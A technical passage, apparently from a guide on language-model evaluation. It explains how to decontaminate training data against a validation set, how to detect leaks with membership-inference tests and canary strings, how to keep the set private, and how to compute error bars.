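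Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the Pile's rate is high because its creators deliberately repeated some sources. The rates count documents, so they can understate how much text was removed. Long documents that people often quote are especially likely to share a paragraph with the benchmark. Magnusson and colleagues note that the method may remove Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, for example. They consider such removals acceptable in language modelling research but advise caution with models for actual use, which should know such texts.

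Removing whole documents avoids gaps in the training text. NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination/Deduplication* describes a tool that cuts out only the matching sections. This keeps most of a long book but can join sentences that were never next to each other. Developers can avoid this by treating the text before and after the cut as separate documents.

Paragraph matching misses any paragraph with even one changed character. It also depends on line breaks. A scanned book may have a break at the end of every printed line, so none of its paragraphs would match a clean edition. Most lines of a poem have fewer than 13 tokens, so a complete copy of the poem could stay in the training data.

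### Counting shared n-grams

An n-gram filter can ignore line breaks because it compares every run of $n$ consecutive tokens. Reflection used runs of 13 tokens to remove Beam's validation text from its training data. If $V$ is the set of distinct 13-grams in a validation sample and $D$ the set in a training document, the containment of the sample in the document is

$$C = \frac{|V \cap D|}{|V|}.$$

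Reflection removed the training document if $C$ was at least 0.3 for any sample. It chose this rule after testing how many copies the filter found and how many of its matches were real, but doesn't report the results.

A run of $\ell$ tokens contains $\ell - 12$ overlapping 13-grams, so a 500-token sample has up to 488 distinct ones. A document that shares 147 of them reaches the 30% threshold, and a copied run of 159 tokens is enough.

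A filter based on document similarity, such as MinHash, would miss most such copies. If the 500-token sample appears in full inside a 20,000-token document, their Jaccard index is at most

$$J = \frac{488}{19{,}988} \approx 2.4\%,$$

while the containment is 100%. A similarity threshold low enough to catch this copy would also match many documents that share only a few stock phrases.

With a fixed percentage, the length of the sample determines how much copying the filter allows.

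| Tokens in the sample | Distinct 13-grams, at most | Needed for removal | Shortest copied run that triggers removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38 | 12 | 24 tokens |
| 500 | 488 | 147 | 159 tokens |
| 5,000 | 4,988 | 1,497 | 1,509 tokens |

A training document could share 1,500 consecutive tokens with a 5,000-token article and still pass. A developer can prevent this by dividing long validation documents into windows of 500 tokens before building the index. Any copied run longer than 316 tokens that straddles two windows then triggers removal.

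Reflection's rule also checks each training document separately. Four documents could each contain a different 125-token part of a 500-token sample, and all four would pass even though together they contain nearly every 13-gram in it. Kocur's containment test avoids this problem because it counts matches anywhere in the training data. A developer can use Reflection's rule to decide which training documents to delete, and Kocur's test to measure how much of each validation document still appears in the training data that remains.

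Scattered changes are harder to catch. If someone replaces one token in ten at random, a 13-gram stays intact with probability $0.9^{13} \approx 25\%$, so the containment of a typical altered copy falls below 30%. Yet Shilov and colleagues found that such a copy still has most of an exact copy's effect on memorisation. Shorter n-grams are more likely to stay intact (43% for 8-grams), but they also produce more chance matches.

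Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, handled this trade-off by filtering medical training data in two stages. They first flagged any training example that shared at least one 8-gram with a benchmark question. They then aligned the flagged example with that question token by token, and removed it if the normalised difference was at most 0.5. This removed 4,197 of 600,361 examples, nearly all from public medical question sets. For running text, the alignment should cover only the matching region, because a long training document will differ from a short sample almost everywhere else.

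*Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) uses a strict rule that flags a document for a single shared 13-gram. It counts a Chinese character as half a word, so a match entirely in Chinese needs 26 characters. The paper describes its counts as upper bounds on real leakage because a partial overlap is enough to flag a document. If the validation text came from court rulings, filtering by this rule would delete every training document that quoted the same 13 words of a statute.

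### Testing only some of the n-grams

Looking up every n-gram in trillions of tokens is slow, so some filters check only n-grams that start a fixed number of tokens apart, a distance called the stride. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one such filter, decon, which AI2 built to screen data for the later stages of the model's training.

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred models, gives the condition under which this shortcut misses nothing. A copied run of $\ell$ tokens contains $\ell - n + 1$ n-grams, each starting one token after the last. With a stride of $m$, the filter is certain to test at least one of them if

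$$m \le \ell - n + 1.$$

The Jais developers used the tool with 8-grams and a stride of 3, which finds every exact run of at least 10 tokens. At the default stride of 10, the tool is certain to find only runs of at least 17 tokens. Some evaluation entries were shorter than that, so 7.61% were at risk of being missed, compared with 0.00% at a stride of 3.

Running text allows a longer stride between tested 13-grams. Testing every 38th one still finds every copied run of 50 tokens and cuts the number of lookups by about 97%. Altered copies need a shorter stride because their intact runs are shorter. If a copy has an extra token after every 20, the stride must be at most 8 to hit every intact run. After a hit, the program must compare the surrounding text before deciding whether to remove the document.

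A program can also check the validation text at intervals. For passages longer than 40 tokens, *Hubble* searches the training data for runs half as long as the passage, starting a new run every quarter of its length. A 500-token passage therefore gives three runs of 250 tokens, and an exact copy of up to 373 tokens can go undetected. Hubble's developers chose this rule to avoid chance matches, but it is too loose for a validation set in which a few hundred leaked tokens could lower a document's loss.

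### Common phrases, spelling and translation

Training data can share a passage with an evaluation item without leaking the item. In one scan for Jais 3, 111,089 lines of training data matched an evaluation item, but 95,400 of these matched only text that many documents share, such as verses from the Quran or standard instructions. The most common item appeared in 11,485 documents. After reviewing the matches, the developers kept the 95,400 lines and removed the other 15,689.

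Several filters discount common phrases automatically. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on the models the Jais developers started from, describes a score in which rare n-grams count for more than common ones. Idahl and colleagues ignored matches on n-grams that occurred 10 or more times in the corpus. Ignoring frequent matches can be dangerous for a validation set, because the most widely copied text is also the easiest to memorise. The promotional passage that Lee and colleagues found throughout C4's training data would count as a common phrase under such a rule and stay in the validation set.

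A better way to decide whether to delete the training documents or the validation document is to check how often the shared passage occurs. If a validation document consists mostly of a passage that occurs thousands of times, the developer can drop that document or score it separately as boilerplate. If an otherwise original document quotes a famous speech, the developer can keep it and score it with and without the quotation, as with court rulings that quote statutes. Neither choice requires deleting every training document that contains the shared passage.

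Small differences in spelling and punctuation can hide copies, so most filters convert both texts to a standard form before matching. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training corpus, standardises Unicode characters, converts capitals to lower case, splits the text into tokens, and deletes common words such as "the". It also removes boilerplate such as exam instructions. Deleting common words makes the match less sensitive to small edits, but a 13-word match may then span more than 20 words of the original, so the filter can miss short excerpts. Developers should make these changes only in the copy they use for matching, because the models must be scored on the author's original text.

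Other languages need their own rules. For Arabic, the Jais developers treated different forms of the same letter as equal and ignored the marks that indicate short vowels. They also counted n-grams with their own tokenizer, which averages 1.86 tokens per Arabic word, so eight tokens cover about four words. With another common tokenizer, which averages 4.17, eight tokens would cover less than two words and match many unrelated passages.

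Standardising a text won't make it match its translation. *Jais 3* acknowledges that its screening can't detect translated or paraphrased items. Developers who translate training data themselves can search the original documents first. The *MultiSynt/MT* corpus, for example, records which English document each translation came from. A developer with an English validation set could search the English sources, then use these records to delete the translations of any matches in all 36 languages. Older human translations rarely have such records, so the developer has to search for the translations by author and title.

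### Code

Magnusson and colleagues did not decontaminate code, because code files consist mostly of short lines that many programs repeat. Paloma's scores on 100 programming languages are therefore not protected against leakage, and the researchers excluded them from their overall comparison of the six models.

N-grams that cross line breaks can find copied functions, but they also match licence headers and routine setup code. A developer can delete headers and comments from the copy used for matching. Renamed variables are a bigger problem, because if every run of eight tokens in a program includes a variable name, renaming all the variables leaves no 8-gram intact. Replacing every name with the same placeholder before matching solves this, but it also makes unrelated short functions look identical. Splitting by repository is more reliable, although it doesn't help with code pasted into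 an unrelated project.

### Semantic duplicates

Some training documents have the same content as a test item but share almost none of its wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call these semantic duplicates in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They define a training example as a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question.

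Researchers searched a 1% sample of OLMo 3's pretraining text and all the data from its later training for overlap with four benchmarks. They embedded about 260 GB of text and found the closest matches for each benchmark question. For two benchmarks of programming problems, a language model then judged which matches were semantic duplicates. It found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the harder competition problems in CodeForces.

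The researchers then applied published decontamination methods to the pairs they had found. The table gives the share that each method removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 50-character string, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-gram overlap, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Full OLMo 3 procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Full Claude Opus 4.5 procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
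| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These rates may be a little too low for unfiltered data, because OLMo 3's developers had already decontaminated part of the corpus, which probably removed some of the easiest duplicates to catch. The main result is still unsurprising, because filters that compare wording can't detect texts that share only their content.

The model that judged the pairs also made mistakes. The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand and found that it recognised at least 96% of exact or equivalent problems. When one problem was only part of the other, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that were not duplicates. The researchers conclude that they underestimated how common semantic duplicates are, but false positives could make their estimate too high. If the judge checks 100 candidates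 for a problem with no duplicates and has a 1.4% false positive rate, it will wrongly report at least one duplicate 76% of the time. A second, stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, but the paper's main text doesn't give the error rate after that check.

The closest match gives a safer estimate for CodeForces. The judge accepted it as a duplicate for 28.4% of problems. If the judge wrongly accepted 5.5% of non-duplicates, at least 24% of problems had a real duplicate as their closest match. The MBPP result is more reliable because about 40% of its close matches were duplicates, far more than the judge's errors could explain.

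### What training on semantic duplicates does

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores by splitting three benchmarks in half and fine-tuning OLMo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half. They then tested the model on both halves. The table shows accuracy on the half that supplied no training questions.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After exact copies of the other half | After semantic duplicates of the other half |
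|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0% | 87.3% | 86.0% to 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 43.4% | 28.4% to 36.8% |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | 46.4% | 48.8% | 53.6% |

Training on semantic duplicates greatly improved accuracy on MuSR, improved it somewhat on MBPP, and did not help on ZebraLogic. Training on similar questions that were not duplicates did not produce comparable gains, so a shared topic can't explain the improvement. It is less clear whether the model learned a general skill. After MuSR training, its score on a related benchmark stayed flat, but that score was already close to chance before training. Training on MBPP duplicates raised accuracy on another programming benchmark from 55.3% to 67.0%, which suggests some of what the model learned was useful beyond MBPP.

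The researchers also tested an amount of duplication based on how often they had found duplicates in real data. They mixed four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions into a set of 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other 125 questions than the same models trained without duplicates. The duplicates made up 5% of the examples because the experiment duplicated half of the benchmark at once. For OLMo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

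These results may not carry over to loss on running text. A model needs the right method to answer a question correctly, and it can learn that method from a semantic duplicate that is worded differently. But loss depends on the probability of every token, including the author's choice between "however" and "but". A paraphrase helps much less with predicting those choices, which is consistent with its small effect on memorisation in the experiments by Shilov and colleagues.

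Gains on unseen examples also mean something different for running text than for benchmark questions. If a model trains on thousands of court rulings and gets better at predicting new ones, it has learned how judges write, which is what a held-out set of rulings should measure. But if practice on similar questions raises a model's score on a general reasoning benchmark without helping it on other reasoning tasks, the higher score doesn't mean the model reasons better in general.

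Facts shared with the training data could still affect the score. Suppose a model scores 0.641 bits per byte on a 1,000-byte report of a football match, or 641 bits in total. If it had also trained on another newspaper's report of the same match, it might predict the scorers and the result better. Saving 6 bits on each of six names and numbers would lower the score to 0.605, an improvement of 5.6%. Validation text about events after the training cutoff avoids this. For older text, a developer could measure the effect by training two small models, one with paraphrases of half the validation documents added to its training data and one without, and comparing their losses. Spiesberger and colleagues measured only accuracy on questions, not loss.

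### Checking the filter

A filter that reports few matches may be broken, or the data may be clean. The first version of the tool in *Olmo 3* failed to remove matches with SQuAD v2, a reading test, because of a preprocessing fault. The easiest way to find such faults is to insert copies of validation documents, in several forms, into a sample of the training data and run the complete filter on it. The sample should be a separate test file so that the copies can't end up in the real training run.

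| Planted copy | Likely cause if the filter misses it |
|---|---|
| The whole document, unchanged | The index is incomplete, or the program misreads the files |
| The whole document inside one 40 times as long | The filter measures similarity instead of containment |
| An excerpt of 200 tokens | The threshold is too high, or the sample is too long |
| The document with one token in ten replaced | The n-grams are too long, or the threshold is too high |
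| The document with different line breaks, capitals and quotation marks | The program doesn't standardise the text properly |

Recall is the share of planted copies that the filter finds, and the developer should calculate it separately for each form and domain. If the filter finds 285 of 300 copies of one form, its recall is 95%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If it finds all 300, its true miss rate for that form is probably below 1%.

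Planted copies measure recall only for the kinds of change the developer thought to include. Natural copies are more varied, but nobody has a complete list of them. *What Should We Remove?* (2026), which compares filters for mathematical training problems, used independent reviewers to decide which matches were real. It could estimate recall only among candidate pairs its own search had returned, so the estimate leaves out any copies the search missed.

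The developer should also read a random sample of matches from the actual training data, including some just below the threshold. If 60 of 100 removed documents matched only by chance, the filter is removing training text unnecessarily, though this loss is usually acceptable in a large corpus. If 40 of 100 documents with a containment between 20% and 30% contain real copies, the threshold is too high and validation text remains in the training data.

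After deleting the matches, the developer should scan the cleaned files again. The Jais developers did this with the data from one late training stage, and the second scan found only three lines, which they had already reviewed and decided to keep. They also recorded that the original scan covered 554 of their 567 evaluation files. Without such a count, a validation file left out of the index would look like one with no matches.

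## Testing for leaks when the training data is closed, and keeping the set private

Decontamination requires access to the training text, which many companies keep secret. An outsider checking whether a validation document leaked can only look for traces of it in the model's probabilities or output. A trace can be strong evidence of a leak, but finding none is very weak evidence that the document wasn't in the training data.

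### Five tests and their assumptions

The simplest test treats an unusually low loss as a sign of a leak. This assumes that the document would otherwise be about as hard to predict as the comparison text. Formulaic text is easier to predict, so some versions of the test correct for difficulty. One divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib. Another subtracts the loss of a smaller reference model, which works only if that model has not memorised the same text.

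Min-K% probability uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. If $E$ is the least likely $k$% of the tokens in a text $x$, the score is

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t \in E} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

With $k = 20$, the score for a 500-token sample is the average over its 100 least likely tokens. A higher score suggests that the model trained on the text. The test assumes that unseen text of the same kind would contain more tokens that are very unlikely, such as those in unfamiliar names and odd phrases.

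A third test gives the model the start of a document and checks whether its output matches the rest word for word. It assumes that the model could not have produced the passage by chance or learned it elsewhere, which is reasonable for a long stretch of original prose but not for a ruling that quotes a statute. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a stricter version that includes no part of the target in the input. The researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and one test question, let them generate past the answer, and looked for other questions from the same test set. After answering one programming problem, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order with their reference solutions, including a typo in the original. Exact matches can still mislead. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, possibly because its sentences come in nearly identical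 pairs, and a model given one can often write the other.

The fourth test uses the order of the documents in a file. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, attribute it to Oren and colleagues. The tester computes the log-probability $\ell$ of the file in its original order $\pi_0$ and in $m$ random orders $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m$. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{j : \ell(\pi_j) \ge \ell(\pi_0)\}}{m+1}.$$

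If the original order beats all 99 random ones, $p$ is 0.01. The test assumes that the original order is arbitrary. News articles sorted by date break this assumption, because earlier reports help a model predict later ones. The developer should therefore shuffle the file once before anyone uses it. The test can reveal a leak of the validation file itself, but not whether a model trained on the same articles from their original websites, where they appeared in a different order.

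The last test compares the document with a freshly written counterpart on the same subject. The two may differ in difficulty, so the tester also needs a reference model $R$ that trained on neither. If $s_M$ is the suspect model's score in bits per byte, the evidence of a leak is

$$D = \big[s_M(\text{new}) - s_M(\text{old})\big] - \big[s_R(\text{new}) - s_R(\text{old})\big].$$

A positive $D$ means the suspect model does better on the old text than the difference in difficulty explains. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) applies the same correction to accuracy on reworded benchmark questions. On HellaSwag, even clean models scored about 21 percentage points lower after rewording, because the rewording made the questions harder. For running text, a person has to write the counterpart, because a machine paraphrase would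 favour some models.

### How well the tests work

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, an open model with public training data. They took unseen documents from the same sources as the training data and discarded any that shared 20% or more of their 13-grams with it. They matched the rest with training documents that had similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar dates and quality. A classifier that used only the documents' words, and not the model, did no better than chance at telling the two sets apart.

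Shi and colleagues measured each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training document above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best methods, including the simple zlib correction, averaged 0.68, but this figure depends heavily on three curated sets of mathematics problems, which were far easier to detect than anything else. On ordinary pre-training text, the unsupervised methods averaged 0.55 and the best reached 0.61. On academic papers, even the generally effective methods averaged 0.50. They tested instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2, and base models might retain clearer traces of their training data.

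An AUC of 0.61 is little use for judging individual documents. If the scores of training and unseen documents follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of unseen documents catches about 11% of leaked ones. In a set of 1,000 documents with 100 leaks, that threshold would flag about 11 leaked documents and 45 clean ones.

An unfair comparison inflated some earlier results. The benchmark WikiMIA treats Wikipedia text from before 2017 as seen and text from after 2023 as unseen, so a method can succeed by separating old subjects from new ones. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) acknowledges that WikiMIA has this problem and that its 2024 update probably does too. The paper's method measures how many n-grams a model's continuations share with the real text, so it also works on hosted models that don't return probabilities.

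Shi and colleagues measured the effect of a poor comparison by replacing their matched training documents with randomly chosen ones. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC rose by 0.29 for the plain loss test and fell by 0.31 for the zlib version. The largest change for any method was 0.42. A mismatch in date, quality or vocabulary can therefore create a false sign of a leak or hide a real one.

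Weak evidence from single documents adds up over a whole set. With an AUC of 0.55, the average scores of seen and unseen documents differ by about 0.18 standard deviations. With 1,000 documents of each kind, that difference is about four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. But a slight difference in difficulty between the two groups would produce the same result. A developer can guard against this in advance by collecting twice as many documents as the set needs, dividing them at random, and using one half while keeping the other private as a reserve. If a model later predicts the half in use clearly better than the reserve, a difference in difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

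### Leaked sentences in LibriSpeech

Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, show how differences in difficulty can complicate a real investigation. They studied LibriSpeech, about 1,000 hours of audiobook recordings with transcripts, which researchers use to test speech recognition. The books come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library that also supplied text for the Pile. By matching whole books, they found that the Pile contained 6,873 of the 11,126 sentences (62%) in LibriSpeech's development and test sets.

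The Pythia models, which trained on the Pile, had slightly lower perplexity on these leaked sentences than on the rest. Tseng and colleagues then scored both groups with simple n-gram models, which predict each token from the few before it. These models had trained on neither group but also had lower perplexity on the leaked sentences, so those sentences were probably easier to predict even without training on them. We therefore can't tell from the Pythia scores alone how much of the gap came from training on the leaked sentences.

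To measure that directly, the researchers trained new models from scratch, some with and some without 82 books containing the LibriSpeech sentences that were missing from the Pile. In one comparison, perplexity per word on the leaked sentences was 123.84 with the books and 126.34 without them, which is a 0.4% fall in loss, from 4.839 to 4.819 nats per word. When a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on every book twice, its perplexity on these sentences fell by 4.7. Adding 82 other audiobook texts instead lowered it by only 0.6, so greater familiarity with old books explains little of the effect.

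This is direct evidence that a leak lowers loss on running text, and that a single copy may lower it only slightly. The models were small by current standards and were trained on at most 60 billion tokens. Loss was also measured on separate sentences. A longer document gives a model more context for recalling the rest, so a leak could lower loss more on longer documents.

### Repetition, corpus size and the limits of a high loss

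*Hubble* inserted known texts, including passages from books and from recent Wikipedia articles, into its models' training data. Each text was inserted between 0 and 256 times, with the number chosen at random, so the texts that were never inserted are a fair comparison for the others. The main models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

The table gives the AUC on passages from little-read books for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Min-K%++ is a variant of Min-K% that compares each token's probability with those of the other tokens the model could have predicted.

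| Copies in the training data | Plain loss | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.813 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.949 |

A text that occurred once in the training data was almost impossible to tell from an unseen one, while one that occurred 64 times was easy to identify. Min-K%++ did best in this test on texts that occurred only a few times, but it was among the weaker methods in the tests by Shi and colleagues, so a developer shouldn't rely on any single method.

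In *Hubble*, the larger model memorised more at the same number of copies, and models trained on 500 billion tokens generally memorised less than those trained on 100 billion. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found a similar effect of more training data for benchmark questions that occurred four times in it. Tseng and colleagues found no such effect when they increased the training data from 15 billion to 60 billion tokens. *Hubble*'s longer runs are probably the better guide to current models, but even 500 billion tokens is far less than many companies use.

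Memorisation also depends on when the inserted texts appear in training. When they appeared only in the first quarter, a 1-billion-parameter model no longer showed signs of having memorised them at the end of training. It memorised more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

High perplexity therefore doesn't prove that a text is absent from the training data. The model may have trained on it once, or early on, and an unusual text can still be hard to predict afterwards. If training lowers the score on a difficult poem from 1.10 to 1.05 bits per byte, the poem still looks harder than average. A model's failure to continue a text verbatim is even weaker evidence that the text is absent. In *Hubble*'s 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to measurably affect loss, but it took 16 to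 affect exact reproduction.

A leak too weak to detect can still matter, because variation between documents makes detection harder but largely cancels out in the validation score, which is an average. Suppose scores vary between documents with a standard deviation of 0.20 bits per byte. An AUC of 0.54 then corresponds to an average advantage of about 0.028 bits per byte, which is 4% of a score of 0.641. Tseng and colleagues measured a much smaller effect, so this example illustrates what near-chance detection can miss and is not an estimate of the usual harm.

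### Whether leakage changes rankings

Singh and colleagues argue that developers have underestimated the effect of leakage. They searched the training data of seven Llama and Pythia models for overlap with 13 benchmarks. For each way of measuring overlap, they estimated how much leakage raised a model's score by subtracting its score on the questions without overlap from its score on the whole benchmark. Searching for long n-grams missed overlap that affected scores, as did ignoring passages that occurred only once in the training data. Larger models generally gained more from leaked questions if they still had room to improve.

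The estimate may be too high for two reasons. Questions that overlap with web text may be easier anyway, as the leaked LibriSpeech sentences were, and Singh and colleagues judge a measure of overlap partly by how large a gain it reveals. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) largely followed this approach and found a large effect on some benchmarks and none on others, including SQuAD and MATH, despite a lot of overlap on those two.

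Xiao and Cheng tested whether leakage changes the ranking of models, since it may not if every model gains equally. They ranked 47 public models on the original questions of four benchmarks and on reworded versions. The rank correlation was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. When they compared the original questions with newly written ones, the correlation was 0.972. Both comparisons suggested that a model had gained more than its peers in only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark.

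They tested their leak detection method on models that other researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on test questions. It flagged most of the models trained on the original wording but missed those trained on reworded questions, which the comparison with newly written questions did detect. In a simulation, the ranking changed little until some models had an unfair advantage of about 16 percentage points, and 95% of the advantages measured in public models were at most 3.5 points. However, a high correlation across 47 models of very different ability is little evidence of how two nearly equal models compare.

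The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found a much more uneven pattern in four recent base models. It recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting a question as wrong if the model had reproduced both the question and its answer.

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
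| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. This adjustment is harsh because ERNIE could probably have answered some of the leaked questions without seeing them. If it could have earned about 70% of its lost points that way, it would still rank first. The result fits Xiao and Cheng's account that rankings change when some models gain much more than others, but it shows that users of current models can't assume such cases are rare.

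None of these three studies measured loss on running text. Accuracy changes only when a leak turns a wrong answer into a right one, while loss changes with every token's probability. Tseng and colleagues saw this difference in speech recognisers built from their models. With the largest model, the leak made the leaked sentences more probable but had no consistent effect on transcription errors. Larger models also memorise more, so a leak can favour them even when it is in every model's training data.

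The harm from a leak depends on how close the compared models are. Tseng and colleagues measured a 0.4% effect from a single-copy leak. If the whole set leaked this way, an effect of that size could reverse the ranking of two models that differ by 0.3%. If only a tenth of the set leaked, the effect would be about 0.04%, too small to matter in most comparisons. Text that occurs dozens of times in the training data is much more dangerous, but behavioural tests also detect it best.

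### Keeping the text out of training data

Because these tests miss most single-copy leaks, preventing leaks is safer than looking for them afterwards. The owner should keep a short list of people who can read the set and a record of every copy. Nobody should upload it in plain text to a website or code repository, or paste documents into a chatbot to ask about an error. Evaluation logs need the same protection, even if they contain only token numbers, because these are easy to turn back into text. The owner should remove any document quoted in a paper from the set.

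Encryption protects stored copies and files sent to collaborators. Posting an encrypted archive publicly with its password beside it will keep out most web crawlers, but anyone can still open the archive and repost its contents. If the set has to stay private, the owner should send the key separately from the files and only to people on the access list.

Open-weight models can run on the owner's machines, so the text never has to leave the owner's control. With a hosted model, the text goes to the company whose future models the owner may want to test. Before sending anything, the owner should get written terms on how long the provider stores inputs, who can read them, and whether it may train on them. These terms may differ between consumer chatbots and business access. Even under good terms, the owner can't see what happens to the text, so it makes sense to record which documents each provider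 has received and test its later models on different ones.

Technical safeguards can reduce this dependence on trust. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced tests of a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks, with partners including the Singapore AI Safety Institute and MLCommons. The tests run in what the company calls a cryptographic "box", which is meant to stop anyone from using the test material to improve later models. Such a system could in principle also score private running text, if it returned only the total loss for each domain.

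### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that the owner attaches to every document so that developers can find and delete the documents before training. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, the practice began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of language model tests. Canaries work only if developers filter for them, and several models, including GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, can reproduce BIG-bench's string. In November 2025, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reported that Gemini 3 also reliably reproduced it.

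This doesn't prove that those models trained on the tests, since the string also appears in blog posts about evaluation. Google searches its training data for benchmark contents instead of canaries. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* objects that this misses benchmarks Google hasn't thought to exclude. In a reply, a person with direct knowledge of Gemini says the method is stronger because it also catches copies that have lost their canary, but would prefer to use both. A developer can't search for the contents of a private validation set unless the owner hands them over, so a canary may be the only protection if the text leaks.

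A canary can also reveal a leak. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, attaches a 28-character canary to every item in its private part. It searches a model's output first for an exact match, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces, and then for strings within a small edit distance. But the canary is also published in the benchmark's code repository, so a model that reproduces it may have trained on the repository and not the private items, unless the model's developers never had access to the repository.

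A canary string can help developers filter the set out of their training data, and it can help the owner detect a leak. Developers can filter only for a string they know, but a string is better evidence of a leak if nobody has published it. The owner can therefore attach two canaries, one public and one secret and random. To test a model, the owner compares its loss on the secret string with its loss on 999 random strings made in the same way. If the secret string has the lowest loss, the p-value is 0.001, and the test doesn't assume anything about how difficult the text is. If the secret string is in every document and the whole file leaks, the string is repeated often enough for a model to memorise it easily. The owner must remove both strings before scoring, and neither helps if someone copies the text without them.

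### Retirement, the reserve and outside checks

A private set becomes less trustworthy as more people read it, more providers receive it and developers base more decisions on it. The owner should therefore choose a retirement date at the start, and make it earlier if the set will be sent to hosted models.

The owner can use the reserve half to check whether the working half has leaked. They open it once, at retirement or when there is reason to suspect a leak, and score the same models on both halves. With 1,000 documents in each half and a standard deviation of 0.20 bits per byte, the smallest difference this comparison can reliably detect is about 0.025. Subtracting a clean reference model's score on each document removes much of the variation. If that cuts the standard deviation to 0.05, the smallest detectable difference falls to about 0.006, or 1% of a score of 0.641. Once opened, the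 reserve is no longer unseen, so the next set needs its own.

Outsiders can't check a hidden set for machine-written text, damaged documents or a choice of domains that favours the owner's model. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) argues that developers who publish results on public test sets should release their training data or report how much of the test material it contains. The owner of a private set could give the developer a Bloom filter of hashed paragraphs, like the one Magnusson and colleagues used, and ask for the number of matches in the training data. Hashes of overlapping 13-grams would be unsafe, because someone who knew twelve consecutive tokens could try every possible thirteenth and recover the document one token at a time.

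How much secrecy a set needs depends on which models it will compare. Developers who train all the models themselves can remove any overlap with the set from their data before training, so they can publish the set from the start. For other companies' models, it is better to keep the set private while it is in use and let an independent reader audit a sample. The owner can publish a cryptographic hash of the file at the outset and the text once the set is retired. Anyone can then confirm that the documents are unchanged, inspect them, and rescore models released before the text became public.

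## Setting the size, computing the score and reporting it

The size of a validation set determines how small a difference between two models it can detect. The number of documents matters most, because tokens from one document resemble each other. A model trained on little text about sailing will do badly on most of an article about sailing, so the article's thousandth token adds little information beyond the first few hundred.

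### Error bars from documents

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The same reasoning works for documents. If the scores of $n$ independent documents have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of their average is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 500 documents and a standard deviation of 0.20 bits per byte between them, the standard error is 0.009. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 0.018.

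Counting tokens instead of documents would make the score look far more precise than it is. Suppose each document has 1,000 tokens and per-token losses have a standard deviation of 2.5 nats. Treating all 500,000 tokens as independent gives a standard error of 0.0035 nats per token, or 0.0011 bits per byte at 4.5 bytes per token, about an eighth of the correct figure. Miller found a similar error in question benchmarks. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled once the calculation accounted for the shared passages.

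Documents can also depend on each other, for example if they come from one site or author. The group is then the independent unit, and the standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(s_i - \bar s)\Big)^2},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of document $i$, $\bar s$ is the average and $g$ runs over the groups. In the extreme case of 50 sites with ten pages each, where all pages of a site have the same score, the 500 pages are worth only 50 and the standard error is 0.028.

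Uneven lengths have a similar effect when the score weights documents by their bytes. If document $i$ has $B_i$ bytes, the set is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i B_i\right)^2}{\sum_i B_i^2}$$

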